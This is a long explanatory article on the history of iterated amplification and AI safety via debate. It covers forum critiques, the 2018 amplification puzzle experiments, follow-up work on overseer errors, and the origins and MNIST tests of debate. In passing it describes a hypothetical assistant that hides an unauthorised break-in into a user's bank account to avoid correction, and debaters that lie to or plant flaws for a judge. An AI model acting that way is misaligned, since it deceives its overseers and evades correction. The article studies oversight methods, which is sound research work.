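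Christiano rewarded the argument because it gave a reason to expect "security amplification" to be harder than it seemed. This was his name for making a system harder to corrupt by combining many copies of it. He also wrote in the prize thread that one of Dai's earlier comments on the subject had forced him to lower his overall goals, although he thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

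### An overseer who sees only small pieces

Saunders's prize-winning post showed how serious the drawbacks of this defence would be. He wrote that readers of Christiano's posts could form two quite different pictures of the overseer.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can look at as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a limited set and passes everything else on unread. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Saunders calculated that these limits correspond to about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

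Low-bandwidth oversight allows so few possible messages that someone could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Saunders used this as a test, arguing that anyone who doubts that many copies of the table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

Saunders thought that many people were mixing up evidence about the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions. The high-bandwidth overseer makes the proposal appealing, because a thoughtful person brings common sense to a problem and might make good decisions without a theory of decision-making. But Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work, and in that version people first have to write down how to reason, and the AI then learns from their instructions. Noticing this made Saunders more nervous about the approach. He still saw value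 in studying the high-bandwidth version, because if it fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too, and if it succeeds, researchers can try to break its steps down further.

Dai then extended his translation example to corrigibility. He argued that helping someone well requires a sense of what they mean and what they would mind, most of which people can't put into words. An overseer who sees only a few words at a time will therefore be too literal and miss ambiguities without realizing it. The system could learn about helpfulness from outside sources, such as books or other people, but then it isn't clear what amplification adds to ordinary machine learning. Consulting people also brings back the original problem, because long conversations may corrupt them and short ones won't convey enough. Dai concluded that he saw no way to learn corrigibility safely.

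Christiano replied that Dai was mostly describing incompetence. An assistant that breaks into the user's bank without knowing the user would object has made a serious mistake, but it isn't incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in to avoid being corrected. He thought competent systems could avoid such obvious mistakes, and that users would usually still be able to fix others.

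The distinction answers part of Dai's argument, because an overseer can be overly literal without being deceptive. But it doesn't show that such an overseer would be competent enough for the scheme to work, and Christiano himself thought Dai's concerns were mainly about competence. He gave Dai the largest share of the prize, and the objection remained unresolved.

### What would have counted as a refutation?

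Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano's replies didn't fit together. Whenever Christiano resolved one difficulty, he seemed to make another worse, and Yudkowsky could see no version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. For example, making the imitation more exact requires a more dangerous imitator, but relaxing it gives up the protection that made the idea attractive. Saunders and Dai had found a similar conflict between protecting the overseer and letting them see enough.

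Christiano largely accepted this list of difficulties but did not see them as a reason to stop. He thought that most of them would also affect MIRI's attempt to understand intelligent agents mathematically before building them. According to Taylor's earlier comparison of the two approaches, he believed that nearly every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a reason that someone can find. The sensible method is then to propose a solution, look for what defeats it, and repeat until you find a solution that works or a reason why none can. The prize followed the same logic. Christiano already knew of many gaps, and he most wanted an argument that every natural way of filling one of them would fail.

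Dai doubted that anyone would find such an argument. Efficient aligned AI systems almost certainly could exist, he wrote in response to Taylor, so there was probably no fundamental reason why people couldn't build one. He expected them to need much more time and money than unaligned systems, for many untidy reasons. If so, Christiano's approach could fail even if nobody ever proved it impossible, and Dai wanted other researchers to pursue different approaches at the same time. Yudkowsky, who didn't believe the scheme would work, still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

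## What did the amplification paper propose and test?

In their October 2018 paper, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether a model can learn a hard task when its training targets come from its own answers to easier questions, even though those answers are mostly wrong at first. The whole scheme depends on a model being able to learn this way. They used five kinds of puzzle with known solutions so that they could check what the model had learned. The paper did not settle the forum critics' broader questions, which were whether people can divide up hard intellectual work and whether a system trained on the combined answers would stay aligned.

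### The training loop

In the paper's notation, H is the human expert, who acts as the overseer. X is the model to be trained, which answers questions directly. Amplify^H(X) is the composite system in which H answers a question with help from copies of X. H' is a second model, which learns to predict what H would do.

To answer a question with Amplify^H(X), H asks X a helpful subquestion and reads the answer before choosing the next one. After a few rounds, H gives a final answer.

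Training takes far more questions than a person could work through, which is why the scheme needs H'. Once H' predicts H's decisions well, it can take H's place, and Amplify^H'(X) can produce answers without a person. Four processes run in parallel:

1. Sample a question, let H answer it with help from X, and record every subquestion H asks and the conclusion H reaches.
2. Train H' to predict those subquestions and conclusions.
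3. Sample many more questions, let H' answer them with help from X, and store each question with its answer.
4. Train X to give the stored answers directly.

Training X on the stored answers is the distillation step. Cotra's summary described amplification and distillation as separate rounds, but here they overlap, so when X improves, the answers it learns from soon improve too. Christiano had described the same pattern a year earlier in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, writing that the fast model "chases this moving target".

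A target that changes too suddenly can make training unstable, so the researchers answered subquestions with a copy of X whose parameters were a running average over about 1,000 training updates, rather than with the newest version. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

### Learning without an external reward

The loop closely resembles Expert Iteration, a method that Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The title refers to a psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. In both Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed at about the same time, the slow part is a search for good moves and the fast part is a neural network that learns from the search.

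Anthony and his co-authors tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their system started with no knowledge of strategy. It learned significantly better than a variant of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the search program it produced beat MoHex 1.0, an established Hex program.

Iterated amplification uses the same loop as Expert Iteration but has no outside score. Every finished game of Hex has a winner, which provides the kind of outside standard Yudkowsky had pointed to in Go. In iterated amplification, no program or person ever tells X whether it answered the original question correctly. The only standard is what H concludes from the answers to smaller questions. According to OpenAI, Expert Iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build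 one from scratch.

The lack of a score was one reason to run experiments. In a discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments. Another commenter suggested that amplification also has some grounding, because the subquestions eventually become simple enough for the overseer to answer without the model. The puzzles in the paper rely on this kind of grounding.

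### Thirteen moves by hand

The easiest puzzle to work through on paper is permutation powering. A permutation is a rule for rearranging a set of things, and its 13th power is the result of applying the rule 13 times.

Eight people sit in numbered seats and all change places at once, following the same rule each time. The person in seat 1 moves to seat 4, and the others move from 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 to 1. Where does the person who started in seat 1 sit after 13 moves?

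Following the rule one move at a time takes 13 lookups. H instead uses the fact that 13 is twice 6 plus 1:

- H asks X where six moves lead from seat 1, and X answers seat 3.
- H asks X where six moves lead from seat 3, and X answers seat 8.
- H looks up where one move leads from seat 8, and finds seat 5.

The answer is seat 5. If σ stands for the rule and x for the starting seat, H has used

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

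H can split every larger power the same way, by halving the number of moves and adding one move at the end if the number is odd.

X can help only if it can already compute sixth powers. It learns those from third powers, and H can work out a third power alone with three lookups (1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2). The paper calls these lookups primitive questions, and H always gets correct answers to them immediately. Targets for squares and cubes therefore become reliable early in training. Once X has learned them, H can use them to get the powers from 4 to 7 right, then those from 8 to 15, and so on up to 63, the highest power in the experiments. By the end, X takes the whole rule as input and answers without subquestions.

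The same example shows what can go wrong without an external reward. Suppose H always forgets the extra move for odd numbers. H would then replace 13 moves with two sets of six, each six with two sets of three, and each three with only two moves. X would learn to report where people sit after eight moves. Everyone is back in their original seat after eight moves under this rule, so X would answer seat 1. Training could still run smoothly, and H, H' and X would all give the same wrong answer.

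Christiano and colleagues recognized how much influence H's way of dividing a question has. They wrote that if an outside measure of quality existed, an AI could search for the predictor that scored best. Without one, that division has to define the task.

### The five tasks

In each task, the model receives all the facts of a puzzle at once, while H learns them only by looking them up one at a time. N is the size of the puzzle, and the last column gives the total number of calls to H during training.

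| Task | Facts | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule that rearranges N items | Where does an item end up after k moves? | Halve the number of moves | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | N definitions, each giving a variable a number or computing it from two earlier variables | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, then ask for the two values it uses | 6,000 |
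| Union find | N points in separate clusters, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in x's cluster? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each six-digit string of 0s and 1s | What is the sum of the values for all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1?0? | Replace the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
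| Shortest path | N points joined by one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

All five tasks would take H a lot of work without X. In wildcard search, a pattern of six question marks matches 64 strings, so H alone would have to look up 64 values. H can instead ask X two questions and add the answers. In sequential assignments, a variable may depend on two others, each of which depends on two more, so the number of steps can double with every layer.

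Shortest path is unusual because H's subquestions aren't always easier than the original. To find the first point on the route from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are neighbours of x, H asks X how far each is from y and keeps the closer one.

X's suggestions are random at first, but once its distance estimates are better than chance, using them to choose between two candidates can improve on a random guess. X then learns to make the improved choice directly. H can also check without X's help whether two points are neighbours, which gives the distance estimates a reliable starting point. If the answers are inconsistent, H returns a question mark to show that the attempt failed.

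### How well did it work?

In the experiments, H was a short program instead of a human, and it divided each question by fixed rules. X was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. The researchers wanted to study the training process rather than invent a new network, so they copied an existing design where they could.

Training started with puzzles of size 8. Whenever X matched at least 85% of the stored answers, the maximum puzzle size increased slightly, up to 64. The stored answers came from Amplify^H'(X), so this rule did not require knowing the correct answers. About half of the puzzles were at the current maximum size and most of the others were smaller, so X kept practising what it had already learned.

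On all five tasks, X performed about as well as a model that learned directly from correct answers. That supervised model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed no labelled answers to the full questions and made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. OpenAI stressed that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

The method saves the expert effort but takes roughly twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. To produce one answer, Amplify^H'(X) runs both X and H' between three and ten times. X then trains on that answer about ten times before the system discards it, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as training on it. If a similar ratio held for real tasks, most developers could probably manage the extra computation, but the paper gives no evidence on whether the ratio would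 hold.

Christiano and colleagues also tracked how correct answers spread from smaller powers to larger ones in the permutation task. X was always less accurate than Amplify^H'(X) on powers of the same size, as one would expect from a model that imitates it. Amplify^H'(X) was in turn slightly less accurate than X on powers half as large, because it needs several of those smaller answers to be right.

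Small errors could have compounded as X learned larger powers. Suppose X loses 1% of the correct answers whenever it learns powers of a new size, and H needs two correct answers from the size below. Squares and cubes are then 99% accurate. Accuracy on the next size is 0.99³, or about 97%, because H needs two correct answers and X loses another 1% in learning the result. After five sizes, accuracy falls to 0.99³¹, or about 73%. If X loses only 0.1% each time, accuracy is still about 97% after five sizes. X must therefore learn the easy questions almost perfectly before its answers can be used for harder ones.

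X did learn them well enough in these puzzles. Its early random answers did not lead training into a stable set of wrong answers, and training did not collapse as the puzzles grew. The paper's main result is that training can be stable even though the model helps produce the targets it trains on, which change as it learns. This addresses a real technical worry about the scheme, though few of the forum critics had emphasized it.

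### What did the experiments simplify?

Replacing the person with a program made the experiment much easier. The program always divided a question sensibly and never misread an answer. H' had to learn only a short set of rules, whereas a person's decisions are more varied and harder to predict. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls to H than their puzzles did. OpenAI wrote that it planned to use an actual person later, and that this would introduce complications.

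The tasks were also unusually well defined. Each had an efficient solution that the researchers knew and withheld from the model, and each answer was either right or wrong. Two correct sixth powers always lead to a correct 13th power, but a good answer about one part of an economic policy might be misleading without the rest. Wei Dai raised the same concern about translating a sentence in fragments.

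X learned only by supervised learning, that is, by copying answers. Copying is reasonable when the answer is a seat number, but a long plan or a robot's behaviour may have many acceptable versions, and rewarding good ones could be more practical than copying one exactly. The experiments also left out the rewards and audits that Christiano mostly relied on to argue that an agent would behave well. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called safe distillation the hardest challenge for the approach and said that, as they understood it, the recent paper hadn't focused on it. A puzzle solver's correct answers give no information about whether a more capable model would hide its intentions.

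The researchers also simplified the choice of training questions. X can help with a hard question only if it has been trained on the subquestions that H will ask. For permutation powering, the researchers made each range of powers (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) equally likely, so squares and cubes made up a fifth of the questions. If they had picked powers from 2 to 63 at random, only about 3% of the questions would have been squares and cubes, and more than half would have come from the highest range.

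Christiano and colleagues could choose a suitable mix of questions because they knew in advance how H would divide each one. In a realistic project, designers would start with questions that people care about and then have to find out which smaller questions the model needs to practise. Christiano and colleagues left removing all four simplifications to future work, which they said would ultimately test whether the method is useful for real tasks that no other training strategy can handle.

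### The transit system

As a realistic case, Christiano and colleagues imagined comparing two designs for a public transit system. People's judgments of the designs may be far from the best possible, and each new result from a real system would take ten years.

With iterated amplification, H would ask copies of X to compare the two designs' usefulness and total cost and to look for risks in each. Other copies could divide these questions further. To judge usefulness, they might ask which routes or groups of passengers each design serves badly, how many people will travel, and how often the system will break down. To judge cost, they might look at similar projects, maintenance, and the disruption caused by building work. They would also have to decide how much a cost today matters compared with one in 20 years.

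H then has to combine the answers, which requires value judgments. For example, one design might be cheaper overall but leave a poor district without reliable service. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn to make such judgments while learning to make sophisticated decisions. This differs from first writing down a goal and then training a capable system to pursue it.

They thought people could probably divide real tasks well enough, for several reasons. The division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X together do only 10% better than one copy, their answer is still a useful training target. The copies can also work one after another, so the tasks don't have to be ones a team could do in parallel. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite their members' conflicting preferences and office politics, whereas every copy of X has been trained only to answer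 the question it receives.

These arguments deal well with the objection that dividing work is wasteful, but less well with Yudkowsky's objection that improvement might stop. A 10% gain over the current X does not guarantee another gain over the next, and the method needs gains to continue until X is good enough for the task. It is also hard to confirm that dividing a task has helped when nobody can check the final answer. A persuasive but mistaken forecast of passenger numbers could lead H to a worse decision than a snap judgment would.

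The comparison with organizations is similarly limited, because their members can learn from one another for years and often find out whether their decisions worked. In the transit example, results arrive too late to use for training. Christiano and colleagues presented the example as a reason to expect success in future experiments and did not claim to have shown that it would work.

### What happens when the overseer makes mistakes?

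Christiano and Shlegeris released their code with a warning that it probably wouldn't run and wasn't intended for reproducing their results. Richard Möhn and William Saunders later adapted it and got it working. Saunders added a task called satisfiability, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In Möhn's version, a very small model reached nearly 100% accuracy on permutation powering after about 4,000 training steps. This gives some support to the original result, although Möhn's version was adapted from the original code rather than implemented independently.

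Möhn wanted to study the effect of overseer errors, which the paper had left out by using a flawless H. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he described a plan to make the overseer fail on purpose and measure how often the whole system then failed. Christiano funded the work. Developers might not need a separate method of "reliability amplification", the subject of one of Christiano's essays, if amplification and distillation reduced errors by themselves, but such a method could be essential if they increased errors.

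Möhn reported his first experiments in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*. "SupAmp" was his name for the paper's system, which combines supervised learning with amplification. One encouraging result was that X became more reliable than Amplify^H'(X), the system it was learning from. In the original experiments, X had always been less accurate than that system.

Random mistakes are hard to imitate, which probably explains the difference. Suppose the overseer answers a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of several wrong answers at random. The correct answer is by far the most common, so a model that learns to give the most likely answer will be right more often than its overseer. The model would then remove some errors instead of passing them on, which would weaken the earlier calculation in which small losses build up from one size to the next.

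The same explanation suggests that the model wouldn't correct consistent mistakes. If an overseer always forgets the extra move for odd numbers, X has a clear pattern to learn and no other source of information that could reveal the error. Mistakes in human judgment are often consistent, since people tend to overlook the same considerations repeatedly.

Möhn chose a tiny model and easy tasks so that he could understand the code and fix problems quickly, but he wrote that this approach yielded few insights. His other results either confirmed what he expected or were useless because of his mistakes, though he was glad to have found these before running more expensive experiments. He planned to repeat the study with reinforcement learning, but he left AI alignment research in 2020. The only experiment report he listed among the project's main documents covers the supervised version.

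## Where did the idea of debate come from?

Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues write in the debate paper that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Irving, the lead author, gave a fuller account in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. Before joining OpenAI's safety team, he had worked at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems. He said he got to debate by thinking a lot about amplification and talking a lot with Christiano.

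### Explanations of explanations

Irving worried that splitting every question into parts would make amplification too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. He was also thinking about alignment in terms of a system that answers questions and people who judge the answers. When people can't understand an answer, developers could train a second module to explain it. But the explanation may be hard to understand too, so they might need a third module to explain the explanation, and so on. For a long time this seemed ridiculous to Irving. He compared it to epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers added to their models of planetary motion.

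He changed his mind because of AlphaGo. He realized that the second module could look for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in the second module's criticism. Each module would then gain only at the previous one's expense, which makes the process a zero-sum game. AlphaGo had shown that machine learning systems could become very good at such games. Two players taking turns could also replace the endless series of modules, which made the design much simpler.

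Irving did not say when he had the idea for debate. The original AlphaGo of 2016 searched through possible moves when it played, but he remembered a program that also searched during training and learned from the results. That description fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. If he meant this program, he probably had the idea between then and May 2018, when OpenAI announced debate. Christiano was using AlphaGo Zero to explain amplification at about the same time.

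The paper's acknowledgements are consistent with this timing. The authors mention many useful discussions at the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy retreat in January 2018, particularly with the philosopher David Manley. Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna commented on early versions of debate. Catherine Olsson and Julia Galef talked with the authors about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Michael Page, Elena Chatziathanasiadou and Alex Ray tried out the game informally, with people playing all the roles.

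### Turning amplification into debate

The debate paper explains how to turn amplification into debate. Irving and colleagues call amplification's main model, X, the Answerer. They split the work of H', the model that predicts the overseer's decisions, between a Questioner that asks the subquestions and a Checker that combines the answers. This lets them change how the Questioner learns without changing the Checker.

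Christiano used the question of how many trees there are in North America as an example in one of his older essays. In amplification, the Questioner asks how many there are in Canada, the United States and Mexico. The Answerer gives three numbers, and the Checker adds them up. The Questioner can divide each country in the same way, until the question is about a single hill where a person could count the trees.

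Developers could stop training the Questioner to copy people's subquestions and instead reward it for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner would then no longer need to ask about every country. If the Answerer had exaggerated the number for Canada, the Questioner could go straight to Canada, then to the province with the wrong number, and finally to a hill. The Questioner would now be the Answerer's opponent in a debate judged by the Checker.

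| Module in amplification | Counterpart in debate | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | One debater | Learns by trying to win instead of copying the amplified system's answers |
| Questioner | The other debater | Learns to expose errors instead of copying people's subquestions |
| Checker | Judge | Decides who won instead of putting together an answer |

If every region splits into three and it takes ten splits to reach a hill, there are 59,049 hills. A debate visits only one of them, so Irving described a debate as a single path through amplification's tree of questions. Beth Barnes, who studied debate with human players at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Filan, imagining one debater with the whole tree in mind and another who moves down it looking for a flaw. If a capable opponent chooses the path and reaches the end without finding a flaw, the judge has some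 reason to trust the rest of the tree.

This reasoning depends on the opponent being good at finding flaws. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving gave the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans when there is exactly one in the world. The opponent can win by pointing to it, but will lose to a false claim if they can't find it.

Irving preferred an adversarial Questioner mainly because people may not know what to ask. He mentioned an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names significantly more often. In amplification, people might split a hiring decision into many sensible subquestions without asking whether the name had influenced them. A Questioner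 that copies them would also miss the problem, but a debater would have a reason to point it out if that helped it win.

Debates can also be shorter. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing two at a time, amplification needs a tree about ten levels deep. In debate, one side names a destination and the other only has to name a better one. But according to the paper, this advantage disappears if developers train amplification's Questioner as an opponent.

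Developers can also make debate more like amplification by training the debaters on statements that people have written. Irving and colleagues therefore call the two schemes approximately equivalent. One remaining difference is that a debater gets feedback on the whole game, whereas amplification gives feedback at every step.

In the forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, one co-author, almost certainly Christiano, described a version of amplification that is even closer to debate. The AI system offers two answers, a person asks it subquestions before choosing between them, and the system is rewarded for the answer the person prefers. The system tries to give the best answer to each subquestion, while a debater chooses answers that support its original position. Irving added that ordinary amplification seems less adversarial because it learns by copying, but that neither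 he nor Christiano wanted to rely much on this.

### Christiano's earlier schemes

A comment by Christiano complicates Irving's story. He wrote that amplification training might never reach an error buried deep in the tree, whereas a debater could deliberately steer towards it, and called this "my main argument in favor of debates in 2015". Random training questions would rarely land on the one hill with a false count. So Christiano was apparently arguing for some form of debate about three years before the paper, and before the first AlphaGo results appeared in January 2016.

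He had described a related scheme even earlier, in the 2014 essay *Of arguments and wagers* (paulfchristiano, 2020), which he later reposted on LessWrong under his username. In it, Alice and Bob disagree, and Judy wants to know who is right but has much less time and knowledge than they do. Alice and Bob bet on which of them Judy would agree with after hearing the arguments.

Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of convincing Judy, so each is willing to risk $2 to win $1. Judy can take both bets. She pays $1 to whoever convinces her and collects $2 from the other, which leaves her with $1. She raises the stakes until this profit pays for her time, and then listens to the arguments. If Alice and Bob instead settle on nearly the same odds, Judy can use those odds as her estimate without listening to the arguments.

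They can bet on each claim within the argument in the same way. The tree-counting example comes from this essay. If someone lies about Canada, the dispute again narrows to smaller and smaller regions until Judy can check the answer. Christiano also suggested replacing the money with "attention points", each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time.

Christiano's essay already has two arguers, a judge who knows less than they do, and disputes that narrow to something the judge can check. He wrote that he had devised the scheme for "delegating decision-making to very intelligent machines", but he did not explain how to train a machine to argue.

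The scheme also needed someone to argue for the truth. When a reader objected that Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, Christiano replied that he was counting on some experts wanting to defend the truth "because it is the truth". The debate paper tries to replace this goodwill with competition, in the hope that an opponent will expose a lie in order to win.

Another part of the idea of debate appears in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an undated essay by Christiano on Arbital. He found it easier to say which of two actions was better than to give one action a score. This suggested a game in which two players each propose an action and the player whose action is preferred wins.

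The game works even when a person's preferences are circular. Someone might prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, so that no plan is best. If a player chooses each plan a third of the time, no opponent can expect to win more often than they lose. Christiano pointed out that one learning system could play both sides. He saw the game as a simpler version of an earlier proposal for approval-directed agents, in which a critic reviewed each action and could make a counterproposal.

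Debate shares the zero-sum structure of Christiano's comparison game and the idea of one system playing both sides. In the comparison game, however, play ends once both players have made their proposals, and they don't argue about them. Christiano considered it an advantage that the game was separate from any arguments between AI systems.

It is hard to say how much these essays influenced the 2018 proposal. Christiano was a co-author, and his ideas could easily have reached Irving through their conversations. But Irving mentioned neither essay in his account, and the paper doesn't cite them. Barnes credited Irving with debate and Christiano with iterated amplification, adding that they were "kind of the same group". Most likely, Christiano had already thought of using arguments to help a weaker judge, and Irving worked out how to turn this into a game for training AI systems.

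### Go, image generators and courtrooms

Go directly influenced the proposal, and the paper uses it to explain how debate works. A beginner can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, is good. But the beginner can ask another copy of the program for its best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and anyone who knows the rules can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

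The comparison gives more reason to think that training can produce strong players than to think that the winner of a debate will be right, because a human judge can pick the wrong winner.

Irving also had a practical reason for choosing a game with two players, one winner and no hidden information. He said machine learning researchers roughly knew how to train systems for such games. The methods for poker, where players hide their cards, or for ten-player games were much more complicated and didn't work as well.

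Irving and colleagues cite the success of generative adversarial networks, another form of competitive training, as a reason to expect that debate could benefit from existing research. In these, one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them apart from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. Neither the paper nor Irving's interview presents generative adversarial networks as a source of the idea of debate.

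Legal argument is another analogy for debate. In court, experts explain technical matters to judges and jurors who know little about them, and Irving and colleagues thought that studying when this works could help people design debates between AI systems. But a lawyer has to argue for a client, while the debaters in the paper can choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer. The proposed game also differs from competitive debating, where speakers lose points if they leave an opponent's argument unanswered, because a debater can win by exposing a single flaw.

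Irving thought there was room to improve on human debates, partly because the people who write the rules have their own interests. He noted that lawyers write the rules for legal debates and tenured professors write those for academic ones.

A forum reader asked why companies don't make competing suppliers debate before choosing one, if this kind of debate works. Another commenter answered that suppliers have private information, so if one makes a false claim about what its product is made of, its rival may know too little about the production process to disprove it.

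The co-author replied that people already do something similar when competing suppliers criticize each other's pitches. He thought AI debaters might have an advantage because developers could let one debater see some of the other's internal calculations, which might reveal a subtle flaw that the other had planted. He also thought using the same model on both sides should make the debaters more equal, but he didn't expect this to help much, since a model may be better at arguing one side than the other.

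## What did the debate paper propose and test?

Irving and colleagues based debate on the assumption that telling the truth is the best way to win. They tested a small version of the game in which programs argue about handwritten digits by revealing pixels, and tried another version informally with people. Neither test could show whether people would judge real arguments well. Most of the evidence on that question dates from 2022 or later, and it is mixed.

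### The game and its central claim

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The judge follows a plain instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, a user can take the system's answer without running a debate. A reward model could also learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most debates for them during training.

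The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this is true, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that a system could get close to this equilibrium by training against copies of itself, and would end up about as capable as an AI trained without safety measures. They didn't claim to have proved any of this. Whether lying is harder depends on the judge and the question, so people have to test this experimentally.

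### Alaska or Bali?

The paper's main example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The judge might have felt sure after the second statement, then sure of the opposite after the third. The debate therefore continues until one debater gives up because they see no reply that would change the judge's mind.

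A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, prices, the weather in each season and perhaps Hawaii as well. This debate covers only passports, but it can stand in for the full comparison if both debaters choose their moves well. Alice raised the passport because it was her best objection to Bali. If Bob can answer it, her weaker objections would probably have failed too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them. But if Alice overlooked a better objection, Bob's win is only weak evidence for Bali.

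The debaters also have to stick to their line of argument. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because she has abandoned her original answer, Alaska. Irving and colleagues were describing the end of training, when both sides already know their best arguments. The rule would be strange in a conversation where people learn from each other.

Alice may also say that she doesn't know. She could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that Alaska can't offset. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward this answer only when a debater defends it successfully, since otherwise debaters could avoid every question.

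The paper proves that, with perfect play, this kind of debate lets a limited but error-free judge solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. Human judges make mistakes and debaters don't play perfectly, so the paper also needed experiments.

### Four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only a few pixels.

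The judge was a neural network that the researchers trained, before any debates, to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (pixels that are part of the written digit). It named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. The researchers then kept it fixed, because training it together with the debaters would have required the correct answers, which debate is supposed to work without.

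One player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing nonzero pixels until the judge had seen four or six. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones.

The researchers ran two versions. With precommitment, the liar named a false digit before the first move, and the judge compared only its scores for the two named digits. Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

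Both players used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations of a game before each move, and neither learned from experience. They ran 10,000 trial continuations, or rollouts, per move and consulted the judge at the end of each one. In the version with precommitment, the researchers played separate games for each of the nine possible lies and counted a win for the liar if any lie worked. They averaged three games per lie so that a lie would not succeed through a lucky search.

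| Pixels | First player | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did better when the liar moved first, because the second player reveals the last pixel. In both versions of the game, the honest player's average win rate was higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

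The paper's abstract reports the largest gains in the judge's accuracy, from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These gains combine the effects of two changes, because players choose the pixels instead of having them drawn at random, and the judge picks between two digits instead of ten. The second change alone raises the accuracy of a blind guess from 10% to 50%. The judge might therefore have scored well above 59.4% on six random pixels if it had only had to choose between two digits, but Irving and colleagues don't report that figure.

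The results without precommitment better show the effect of choosing pixels, because the judge always has ten options. Without precommitment, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Precommitment adds another 14.5 and 25.5 points. Some of this further gain comes from the judge having fewer digits to choose from and some from the liar having to defend one answer, and the experiment can't separate the two. The liar could also use the best of nine lies, which partly offset the judge's shorter list. Precommitment is still closer to the proposal, in which debaters state their answers at the start.

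Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The honest player could have disproved these lies by showing an empty spot where an 8 or a 9 would have a stroke, but sometimes lost because the rules allowed players to show only nonzero pixels.

### Cat or dog?

To test debate with people and language, Irving and colleagues built a website where two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a human judge doesn't. The players argue in writing and can draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image. Each may reveal only one pixel per debate. The researchers recommended assigning the sides at random, since both players might otherwise choose to be honest.

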